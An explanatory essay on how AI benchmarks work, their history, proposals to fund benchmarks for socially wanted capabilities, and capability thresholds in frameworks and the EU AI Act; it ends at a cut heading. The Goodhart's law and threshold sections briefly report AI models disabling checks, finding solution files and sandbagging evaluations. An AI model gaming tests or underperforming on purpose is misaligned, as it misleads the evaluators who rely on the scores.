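# Using benchmarks to decide which AI capabilities society wants

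## What a benchmark is and how it becomes a goal

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Aspen Digital, in a primer for journalists and policymakers, describes benchmarks as a type of standardized test. Some are taken from human exams, such as the MATH dataset, which consists of problems from past high-school mathematics competitions. Others ask a system to find breast cancer in MRI images or to answer graduate-level questions in many fields. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) gives a frequently cited definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a research community takes to represent a task or set of abilities. Whether a score does represent them is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability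 it is meant to measure.

### From one question to a published score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a 1990s dataset of handwritten digits.

The problem is to look at a small grey image and name the digit in it, from 0 to 9. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the usual version of the dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every image is labeled with the correct digit, which is the reference answer. Suppose a program is given the pixels of a test image that shows a sloppy 7. If it returns 7, the error for that image is 0, and if it returns 1, the error is 1.

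The metric is the rule that turns all these answers into a single number. Here it is an average over the n test images:

error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the program's answer, and ℓ equals 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The sloppy 7 is therefore worth a hundredth of a percentage point.

A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal one on his website for several years. On 2 February 1999, the simplest method listed had an error rate of 12.0%, or 1,200 of the 10,000 test images. The plainest version of LeNet-5, a neural network, had an error rate of 0.95%, and the best entry had 0.7%. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, or 13 images, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

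According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the 0.95% error rate estimates how often the program would misread new digits of the same kind. The estimate holds only if the test images played no part in building the program, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. The original government data didn't meet the second condition, because the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students, so MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again. A broader conclusion, such as that computers are getting better at recognizing images in general, needs further assumptions and evidence for them.

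Benchmarks for language models have the same parts, but they are harder to score. The model replies in free text, so somebody has to decide whether "about 3.5 km" matches the reference answer "3,500 metres". *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists prompt templates, rules for extracting an answer from a reply, and a second language model that checks whether two answers are equal. When a task has many acceptable answers, graders use a rubric, a set of explicit criteria for each level of quality. The output still looks like LeCun's web page. On 6 October 2026, the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%.

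### Benchmarks and other evaluations

"Evaluation" is the broader term and covers any structured test of an AI system, but usage varies. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testers, explains in a footnote that it uses "evaluation" for a set of tests, while others call such a set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

The guide covers automated tests and leaves several other kinds to other documents. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. In expert assessment, specialists judge whether it can do specialized work at a professional level. A human uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only, say, an internet search. A chemistry benchmark gives the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. That score doesn't establish whether a novice with the model gets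 further than a novice with a search engine, which an uplift study could show.

Benchmarks are popular partly because they take little time and money to run. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot meet every objective. NAAIMES warns that once testers decide to automate grading, they come under pressure to test whatever a machine can score, even if they care about something else.

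Aspen Digital says developers use benchmarks early, when they are defining what a project is for, and do red-teaming and impact assessment after they have built and deployed the model. Developers also red-team models before release, but a team can adopt a benchmark as its aim even earlier, before it has a system to test.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a system can do, while a tendency, or "propensity" in the research literature, is something it is inclined to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that call for evaluators to consider both.

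*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still assign responsibilities unfairly because it favours one gender or age group, and making it better at scheduling would not fix that bias.

The two also behave differently as quantities. In the statistical model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take over from human testing, the chance of success on a task is

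P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency they use a hill, which they build by multiplying two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂. One item offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. The best option is the 50% chance of $30, but a reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

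People setting targets can therefore aim for the highest possible capability score, but they need to specify a range for caution. Ordinary test scores can also fail to separate capability from caution, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer. According to NAAIMES, evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a capability may have to rewrite their prompts until the model refuses less often.

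### How the measure became the goal

*More than Marketing?* (2024) traces benchmarks to tests of computer hardware, which helped buyers choose among a growing variety of products. Raji and colleagues describe buyers running the same program on several computers to see which one suited them best.

AI research managed without benchmarks for about three decades. Its main patron was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which gave large grants to a few elite laboratories and asked for little in return. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), one veteran recalls the performance metric of those days as "Oh my God it does that?" The fullest history of the period, Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), draws on 45 interviews and on archives. It reports that DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work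 they were funding, so they watched how nervous the speakers looked. In the 1980s, commercial AI systems fell short of what had been promised and funding dried up, in what became known as an "AI winter".

In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a way to fund speech recognition without being fooled. Teams would compete to transcribe a recording they had not heard before, and the team with the most words right would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical method won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

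Measuring word accuracy had settled a dispute between two schools of thought that years of argument had failed to settle, and it also changed how people worked. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who recalled that researchers who at first objected to a test twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour." Church calls this hill climbing, which means making a change, checking the score, and keeping the change if the score went up.

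Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reverses part of this history, describing the 1987 result as helping to cause an AI winter that lasted 25 years. In Koch and Peterson's account, the winter came first and the benchmark was DARPA's response to it. *Datasets* also describes a funding winter already under way in the mid-1980s. The academic version is more convincing because funders had already lost patience when Sears made his proposal, two years before the contest. In that version, the benchmark was a way to restore funding.

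Koch and Peterson found that papers gradually came to need a state-of-the-art benchmark result to be published at the major machine-learning venues, though such a result didn't guarantee publication. Researchers also stopped competing on qualities that the results table left out. For example, papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of training data and so favor methods that learn from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced them.

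The most famous contest was the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 its organizers held a yearly competition, best known for the task of sorting images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat every rival's error rate by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it ran on graphics cards, which let its creators go from 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. Koch and Peterson counted methods across 90,000 papers and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while work on the alternatives stagnated. As they note, one competition can't take all the credit. The ImageNet win was the most visible, but neural networks were winning on other datasets too, and faster chips and bigger datasets had made these wins possible.

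Benchmark scores attracted funding, and a growing share of it was private. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings, and 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 submissions. After 2012 large technology firms invested heavily in computing power and data and, according to Koch and Peterson, began to replace government as the strongest outside influence on the field.

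For these firms a benchmark score is also advertising. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that a laboratory that beats the record gains praise, downloads, citations and public trust. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) did not believe that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, though a reader might conclude so from the published numbers alone. Marie complained that companies often publish such numbers with very little information about how they ran the tests.

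With that much at stake, developers train for the test. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some teams choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. They also cite LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said of the company's Llama 4 models that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The evidence about Llama 4 is stronger, since it is an admission by someone who worked at the company, while the SWE-bench claim is an assumption about what developers do.

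### Goodhart's law

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes Goodhart's law as a warning against applying competitive pressure to a statistical measurement. That is, once people compete to raise a number, it becomes a worse guide to what it stood for.

As long as nobody cares much about a test, a system scores well mainly because it is good at the task. When a high score brings grants or customers, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to get it. They can drill the system on the kinds of question in the test and neglect the rest of the subject. The system can also find a shortcut by itself. NAAIMES lists AI models that search for the answers online, disable the checks their code would have failed, or come across solution files that someone left in the test environment.

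Goodhart's law describes a tendency that is stronger in some cases than in others. Word accuracy was already a crude measure in 1987, since it ignored how common a word was or how much it mattered to the sentence. DARPA's contestants worked hard for years to improve their scores on it, yet many people now credit Wayne's programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied where they go wrong.

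DARPA's contest also shows a public body choosing the target. The agency picked the problems, broke them into measurable tasks and paid the winners, and researchers went along partly because they had few other sources of money. Leading AI companies today are not short of funders. Most targets since then have come from inside the field, and Aspen Digital observes that researchers' own goals have driven the choice of benchmarks, with little say for the general public. Some choices look almost accidental. Of ImageNet's 1,000 competition categories, 118 were breeds of dog and three were kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), and *Datasets* could not fully establish why. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." If benchmarks already direct AI development,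 should a society choose them deliberately, and can it?

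## The case for benchmarks of the capabilities people want

The people who answer yes usually begin with the tests that AI developers already publish. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, looked at model cards, the documents in which companies describe what a new model can and can't do. It estimates that about half of the evaluations in them measure general capabilities, such as coding and writing, and half measure dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is a rough impression, because BlueDot doesn't list the cards it looked at. Listwan (2025), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, looked at AI benchmarks more broadly and found that most measure skills that are easy to score and sell, such as mathematics and programming. By either account, few tests measure whether a model can help develop a vaccine or defend a hospital's network.

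Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang blame incentives for this in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Companies favour benchmarks that improve the next product, and academics favour specialized tasks that will lead to a publishable paper. Neither group would benefit quickly from a benchmark for problems such as keeping the electricity grid resilient. A company might still build such a test for its own use, but would have little reason to share it. Nobody in particular therefore has a reason to pay for a good public test, even though everyone would gain from one.

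The lack of a benchmark may also slow progress on a capability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of continual learning over long periods, which AI systems do badly, perhaps partly because no strong benchmark for it exists. Poor performance could also explain the missing benchmark, since it is hard to write a good test for something that no system can yet do.

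Isabella Duan had earlier made a similar argument about AI safety research. AI companies want their systems to be both safe and impressive, Duan reasoned, so they may avoid creating a safety benchmark that would make their own models look bad. Junior researchers also have little reason to create one, because few new benchmarks catch on. Duan hoped that a popular benchmark for a trait such as honesty would start a "race to the top" among companies. She also hoped it would draw in Chinese researchers, since competition over benchmarks crosses borders more easily than most policy. The later proposals also use competition, but for a much wider range of goals.

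### What the proposals ask for

BlueDot Impact wants model cards to report on four more areas. The first is safety research, such as helping to work out what happens inside another AI system. The second is cyber defence, where it wants tests of detecting intrusions and patching vulnerabilities as well as the more usual tests of breaking in. The third is pandemic preparedness, which would include developing vaccines, tracking disease and distributing protective equipment. The fourth is reliable information, which covers fact-checking and spotting coordinated disinformation campaigns. BlueDot expects AI capabilities to grow very quickly and wants the beneficial ones to stay well ahead of the dangerous ones.

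BlueDot suggests two ways to find good tasks. The first is to take a safety project a person has already completed, ask a model to reproduce it, and turn the step where the model gets stuck into a test. The second is to ask safety researchers to write down, for a couple of weeks, every time an AI tool fails them. BlueDot also warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". Better Python coding helps everyone, including people with bad intentions, whereas better use of TransformerLens, a software library for studying how language models work internally, removes an obstacle specific to safety research.

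Krier and Wang propose a new US government office called TELOS, short for Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science. Its staff would decide what the country needs, invite bids from outside experts, consider unsolicited ideas, and support good benchmarks that lack money, but would not build benchmarks themselves. Once a benchmark was running, TELOS would endorse it and host a public leaderboard. A 12-month pilot, probably inside NIST, would have around ten programme managers. In the first three months, a group drawn from several agencies would pick five challenges. Of the $50 million budget, $5 million would go to each evaluation and $25 million to staff, workshops and expert advice.

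The budget looks comfortable. Krier and Wang cite two benchmarks as a guide to costs. TheAgentCompany took 3,000 person-hours to develop, which they value at nearly $1 million, or over $300 an hour. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had about a thousand contributors and a prize pool of $500,000, though Krier and Wang say its actual costs were far higher.

To qualify for TELOS, a problem would have to be clearly important, technically demanding, neglected, and capable of transforming a field. Krier and Wang add three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: a vast number of possible solutions to search through, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a reliable simulator. These conditions suit the search for a new material much better than they suit some of the essay's own examples of neglected problems. A test of how AI behaves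 in a geopolitical crisis, for instance, would have few real cases to draw on and no agreed way to score an answer. If TELOS applied its criteria strictly, it would exclude some of the neglected problems it was meant to address.

The pilot would count as a success if it commissioned five evaluations, leading AI companies adopted them, and scores began to rise. All of that could happen without benefiting a single patient or electricity customer, though more would be a lot to expect within a year. IFP is still looking for people to carry out the proposal.

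Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, set out a third version in July 2025 in The Regulatory Review's *It’s Time for Humanity’s Best Exam for AI*. Its example targets come with numbers:

- detecting early diabetic eye disease from retinal scans with over 95% accuracy
- designing three new antibiotics that work against drug-resistant bacteria, within a year
- a catalyst that captures carbon dioxide from the air 20% more efficiently
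- six hours' warning of local flash floods with 90% accuracy
- six-month study plans that raise students' results by an average of two grade levels.

Only the eye-disease and flood targets look like benchmarks in the usual sense, because a computer could score answers against past scans and floods. Testing the antibiotics would take laboratory work, and testing the study plans would take six months with real students. In those cases the exam would resemble the prize competitions run by the XPrize Foundation, which Frazier cites as a model. An independent consortium of academics, nonprofits, subject experts and civil-society groups would choose the tasks, perhaps starting from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and update them regularly.

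Frazier also wants to change how people talk about AI, because newspaper coverage of dangerous-capability tests and of exams with names like Humanity's Last Exam leaves readers anxious. Regular news of progress on eye disease or floods would balance that coverage. Frazier answers the worry about gaming by arguing that messy real-world problems are harder to cheat on than narrow technical tests. This is convincing for the antibiotics, since the bacteria either die or survive, but less so for the retinal scans. If fewer than 5% of the people in the test set had the disease, a program that called every eye healthy would meet the 95% target.

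### From evaluation to training environment

In the speech contests of the 1980s, researchers improved their systems' scores by hand. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, can automate much of this work. BlueDot points out that a good evaluation already contains most of what reinforcement learning needs.

In one of its example tasks, a model receives the genome of a new pathogen and must list, in order, the ten earlier papers most relevant to developing a vaccine. Someone has to collect suitable genomes and write a rubric that defines a relevant and complete list. In an evaluation, the model answers, a grader (often a second model) scores the answer with the rubric, and the average score goes into a table.

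In a training environment, the score goes back to the model as a reward. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the same genome and the grader gives them 3, 4, 4 and 9 out of 10. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average from each score:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the score of the attempt and r̄ is the average, here 5. The results are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the last one become more likely and answers like the others less so. It repeats this over many genomes and many rounds. The evaluation's rubric has become the reward function, and its test cases have become the training tasks.

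This strengthens the proposal because a training environment gives a company a way to improve, in addition to the reason a leaderboard provides. It also makes prestige less important. BlueDot says that companies will pay for these environments, and that a first set might contain about 100 problems, which two people working full-time might finish in a month. A small group could therefore influence a model without first persuading the whole field to adopt its benchmark.

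A team that trains on its benchmark has to hold back some test cases so that it has unseen ones to measure progress with. If the grader gives too much credit for famous papers, training will teach the model to list them. BlueDot also advises evaluation writers to err on the side of making tasks too difficult, which keeps a benchmark useful for longer but can make it unsuitable for training. If all four attempts at a genome score 0, every advantage is also 0, and the model learns nothing from them.

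Because there is a market for these environments, some may not need money from philanthropists or governments. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post about funding, cites the maxim "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free" and argues that a funder needs an especially strong reason to think companies wouldn't build a given evaluation themselves. Customer demand varies a lot across BlueDot's four areas. Plenty of businesses will pay for better cyber defence, but far fewer customers want a system for allocating protective equipment in a pandemic before one starts, so public money would probably make more difference there.

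### An example: predicting Phase III trials

Krier and Wang write that nearly 90% of promising drugs fail, often because they turn out not to work after a company has already spent a lot of money on them. As one target, they suggest that TELOS fund a large, anonymized dataset of past trials and then a benchmark with the objective "predict Phase III success from early data". Phase III trials are the large, expensive studies that usually come last before a regulator decides whether to approve a drug.

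Part of the dataset already exists. In *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes*, Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues (2024) built a free dataset covering about 125,000 drug trials, using the US trial registry, published abstracts, news stories and the companies' share prices. The models they tested on it read descriptions of each trial, such as the disease, the treatment and the rules on who could take part. Krier and Wang also want data from preclinical research and biomarkers (biological signs such as the level of a protein in the blood). Companies keep much of this data private, so the case for publicly funding it is much stronger than the case for funding another collection of public records.

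The next step is to define success. Gao and colleagues define it for Phase III as regulatory approval, but US approval documents don't list the trials' registry numbers, so in practice they need substitutes. They label a trial a failure if the sponsor terminated, withdrew or suspended it. They label a completed trial a success if it reported a statistically significant result (p < 0.05) on any of its primary endpoints, the main outcomes it set out to measure. They label the rest using other evidence or an expert's judgment. These rules mislabel some trials. About 1,200 terminated trials had reported at least one significant primary result, and some had stopped for reasons unrelated to whether the drug worked.

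Accuracy would be a poor metric. In an older dataset described in *SPOT* (2023), 67.8% of Phase III trials succeeded, so a program that always answers "success" would be right 67.8% of the time without using any information about the drugs. A better metric is the AUC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen successful trial a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The standard models that Gao and colleagues tested on recent Phase III trials scored between 0.59 and 0.62.

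The AUC only checks the order of the forecasts. A company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars also needs to know whether "80% likely" means 80%. The Brier score measures this as well:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Always answering 67.8% on the older dataset gives 0.678 × 0.322, or about 0.218, and a useful system has to beat that. Even this baseline is slightly unfair to the system, as *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) notes about a similar one, because nobody knows the success rate of the test trials until they have finished.

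*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) is the most careful study of how such a benchmark can go wrong. Fezzi tested four language models on whether they could predict if each of 675 Phase III cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. This task is easier to score than the one Krier and Wang propose.

The registry's "enrolment" field contained information about the outcome. For a finished or stopped trial, it records the number of patients who actually joined, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.755, higher than the 0.716 of a conventional machine-learning model that used all the fields. Planned enrolment, which was available before the trial began, did no better than chance.

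The models could also identify many of the trials from memory. Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrolment from each record and asked the models to identify the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, and the weakest model did so for 43%. Claude's AUC on these trials, without enrolment, was 0.899. On 136 trials that the registry first listed as completed or terminated after 1 December 2025, its AUC was 0.722, and the other three models scored between 0.57 and 0.65. The newer trials may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but anyone who saw only the 0.899 would be far too confident in the system.

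A third weakness is that many trials stop for reasons other than the drug failing to work. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's wider dataset, the reported reason was lack of efficacy or futility for only 15.7%, trouble recruiting patients for 28.1%, and administrative, business or funding reasons for 16.6%. A team could therefore raise its leaderboard score by training a system to predict which companies will run out of money, which would be useful to investors but wouldn't help anyone choose a better drug.

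A contest already exists that avoids the first two problems. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform, built by researchers at the University of California San Diego and the publisher Elsevier, that runs four rounds a year. Entrants predict the results of clinical trials, such as whether patients on a drug will do significantly better than the comparison group. They submit before a three-month window opens, and the organizers score only trials whose results first become public during that window. Entrants may use any method, including searching the web, because the results aren't public yet. As a check, researchers spent two to four hours on each of 50 trials from the earlier test sets, looking for results that had come out too soon. They found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

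On two sets of questions from 2025, Wang and colleagues found that simple statistical models did about as well as language models and sometimes better. Language models compared slightly more favorably in Fezzi's later test. On the 136 newer trials, Claude scored well above the conventional model's 0.566, though the margin of error just includes no difference.

CT Open shows that a benchmark much like Krier and Wang's example can be built without a new government office. TELOS could still add the companies' private data and some official prestige. The contest is less useful as a training environment, because a three-month wait for the reward is too long. Its organizers provide over 15,000 older questions for training, but the answers are already public, so a model may have memorized some of them.

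### Do benchmarks redirect research?

These proposals all assume that developers will work toward a new target. Krier and Wang quote Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser: "what we measure is what we get more of." Their evidence is that capabilities improve whenever a benchmark becomes popular. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems released in 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months.

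This is weak evidence of influence, because models were getting better at almost everything in those months, including skills that had no famous benchmark. A benchmark may also become popular because companies have already decided to work on the skill. Spending is slightly better evidence. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites a report that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But that money may raise the score on a single attempt without changing what the company researches. The 2012 ImageNet result is just as hard to interpret.

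Krier and Wang's best example is CASP, a contest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the early 1990s researchers were reporting rapid progress, but some of their predictions were of structures they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a blind test to prevent this, and it has run every two years since. Laboratories supply structures they have worked out by experiment but not yet released. Teams predict these structures from the sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The usual score, GDT, is the average percentage of the chain that lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

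Progress came in small steps for decades before deep learning transformed the field (Wodak, Vajda and colleagues, 2023). According to CASP's own history, teams first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4, which *From CASP13 to the Nobel Prize* (Abbass, 2025) calls unprecedented. Moult announced that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Two of AlphaFold2's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

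CASP helped AlphaFold by giving DeepMind a precise target and a test that DeepMind didn't control, so other scientists had good reason to believe the result. It probably helped the rest of the field too, since the second-best method in 2020 beat the best one from 2018. But the contest had already run for more than twenty years without producing a breakthrough, and a good benchmark was not enough until deep learning provided a suitable method. We don't know how much later AlphaFold would have arrived without CASP.

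CASP was cheap by comparison with TELOS. The US National Institutes of Health gave it $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. That is about an eighth of what TELOS would spend on a single evaluation, although CASP also depends on laboratories to supply the answers.

One study does try to estimate what would have happened without TREC, a benchmark for search systems that NIST has run as a yearly contest since 1992. Charles Wayne, who had organized DARPA's speech contest, asked Donna Harman of NIST to help build a large collection of documents for testing search software. It held about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection previously in common use. Harman persuaded DARPA to share the collection and built a public competition around it.

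NIST later hired the research institute RTI to assess whether this had been worth the money. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, asked search researchers to compare the real world with one in which TREC had never existed. On average, these researchers thought that web users in 2009 could find what they wanted in about half the time it took in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. The study estimated the benefit to researchers alone at $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent. Of the 61 academics in the US sample, 67% also believed that TREC had led more students to take graduate degrees in the field.

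There is some reason to doubt the 32% figure. It is an average of opinions, and nearly all of the US respondents had used TREC's data in their own work. The comparison also assumes that nobody else would have built a large test collection in almost two decades, while web search became an enormous business. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its collections hadn't kept up with those of the search companies. That period covers most of the ten years for which the respondents gave TREC a third of the credit. Varian also wrote that TREC "revitalized" search research, so its early influence is easier to believe than the percentage.

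CASP gave researchers unseen protein structures and TREC gave them a large enough collection of documents, which they badly needed. A new benchmark for language models faces much more competition. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) says that well-cited benchmarks keep their position because researchers expect one another to report scores on them, even when a more specialized test would suit the work better. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite evidence that research increasingly concentrates on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions. If that is right, benchmarks do steer research, but new ones will struggle to displace those already in use. Private data on failed drugs would give developers a reason to participate that another leaderboard might not.

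## The case for benchmarks that mark dangerous capabilities

A test of a dangerous capability doesn't have to become popular with researchers to affect AI development, because its influence comes from a rule about what must happen when a model reaches a certain level. Some people who want to steer AI by testing therefore argue that a society should start by defining which capabilities it does not want yet. Most of these rules hold a capability back only until adequate safeguards exist.

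People probably agree more easily on harms than on goals. Those who disagree about whether flood warnings matter more than new antibiotics will mostly agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a stranger make nerve gas. The market also gives companies less reason to test for dangerous capabilities than for useful ones. Customers pay for many useful capabilities, but a company earns nothing by finding out that it should delay its own product.

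People can also agree on what to do about a capability without agreeing on when it will arrive. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a US funder, discusses "if-then commitments", under which a developer must do Y if its model can do X. Someone who expects X next year can sign, and so can someone who thinks X is decades away and expects not to have to act until then. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. However, Open Philanthropy warned that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations were not on track for this role.

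### From a feared harm to a rule

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must act. Whoever writes one has to name a harm, choose a test, set a level and decide on the response. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are large AI developers, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how they do this.

Specialists begin with a harm, such as a person with basic technical training making and releasing a biological weapon. They work out how this might happen and where such a person would get stuck. They may decide, for example, that the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, and that written knowledge is easy to find.

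The least demanding test compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. Both models take benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest an attacker. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop testing. If it doesn't, the developer next tests whether the model removes the obstacle the specialists identified, such as the lack of bench skills. The most demanding test is a human uplift study in which novices simulate a long sequence of the necessary steps.

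Setting a level is hard, partly because these simulations are small. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. If a rule required action above 10 points of uplift, the developer could not tell whether it applied.

Benchmarks are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at showing that a model has them. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through growing a virus, but the Forum's members treat a high score mainly as a reason to run a more expensive test.

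Goodhart's law also works in the opposite direction here, because a developer with a product to release would like a low score. Low scores are easy to get, since the evaluators can put little effort into prompting or the model can refuse questions it could answer. The Forum also lists sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. A public leaderboard at least gives companies a reason to get the best performance from their models.

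OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example of this arrangement. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

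No benchmark score triggers these rules automatically. An internal group reviews the test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The threshold as written left room for judgment, and a less cautious company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

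The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves little if a rival sells the same capability. But it makes a single company's promise weakest when competition is most intense, which is a good reason for a threshold that applies to every developer.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

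The European Union has such a threshold in Article 51 of its AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk". One way a model can qualify is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.

Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score. It instead presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

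training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words into which the software splits a text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be over it.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The criteria it must consider include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission may also change the threshold or add benchmarks as the technology changes.

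A provider whose model qualifies under Article 51 must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider doesn't have to stop training or withhold the model, so Article 51 is closer to a rule about who needs an inspection than to a limit on what anyone may build.

A computing threshold has the great advantage that a company knows before training starts how much computing it will use. But developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed line at 10²⁵ will miss a growing number of capable models unless the Commission uses its other powers. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based on what the training had achieved.

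### What perplexity measures

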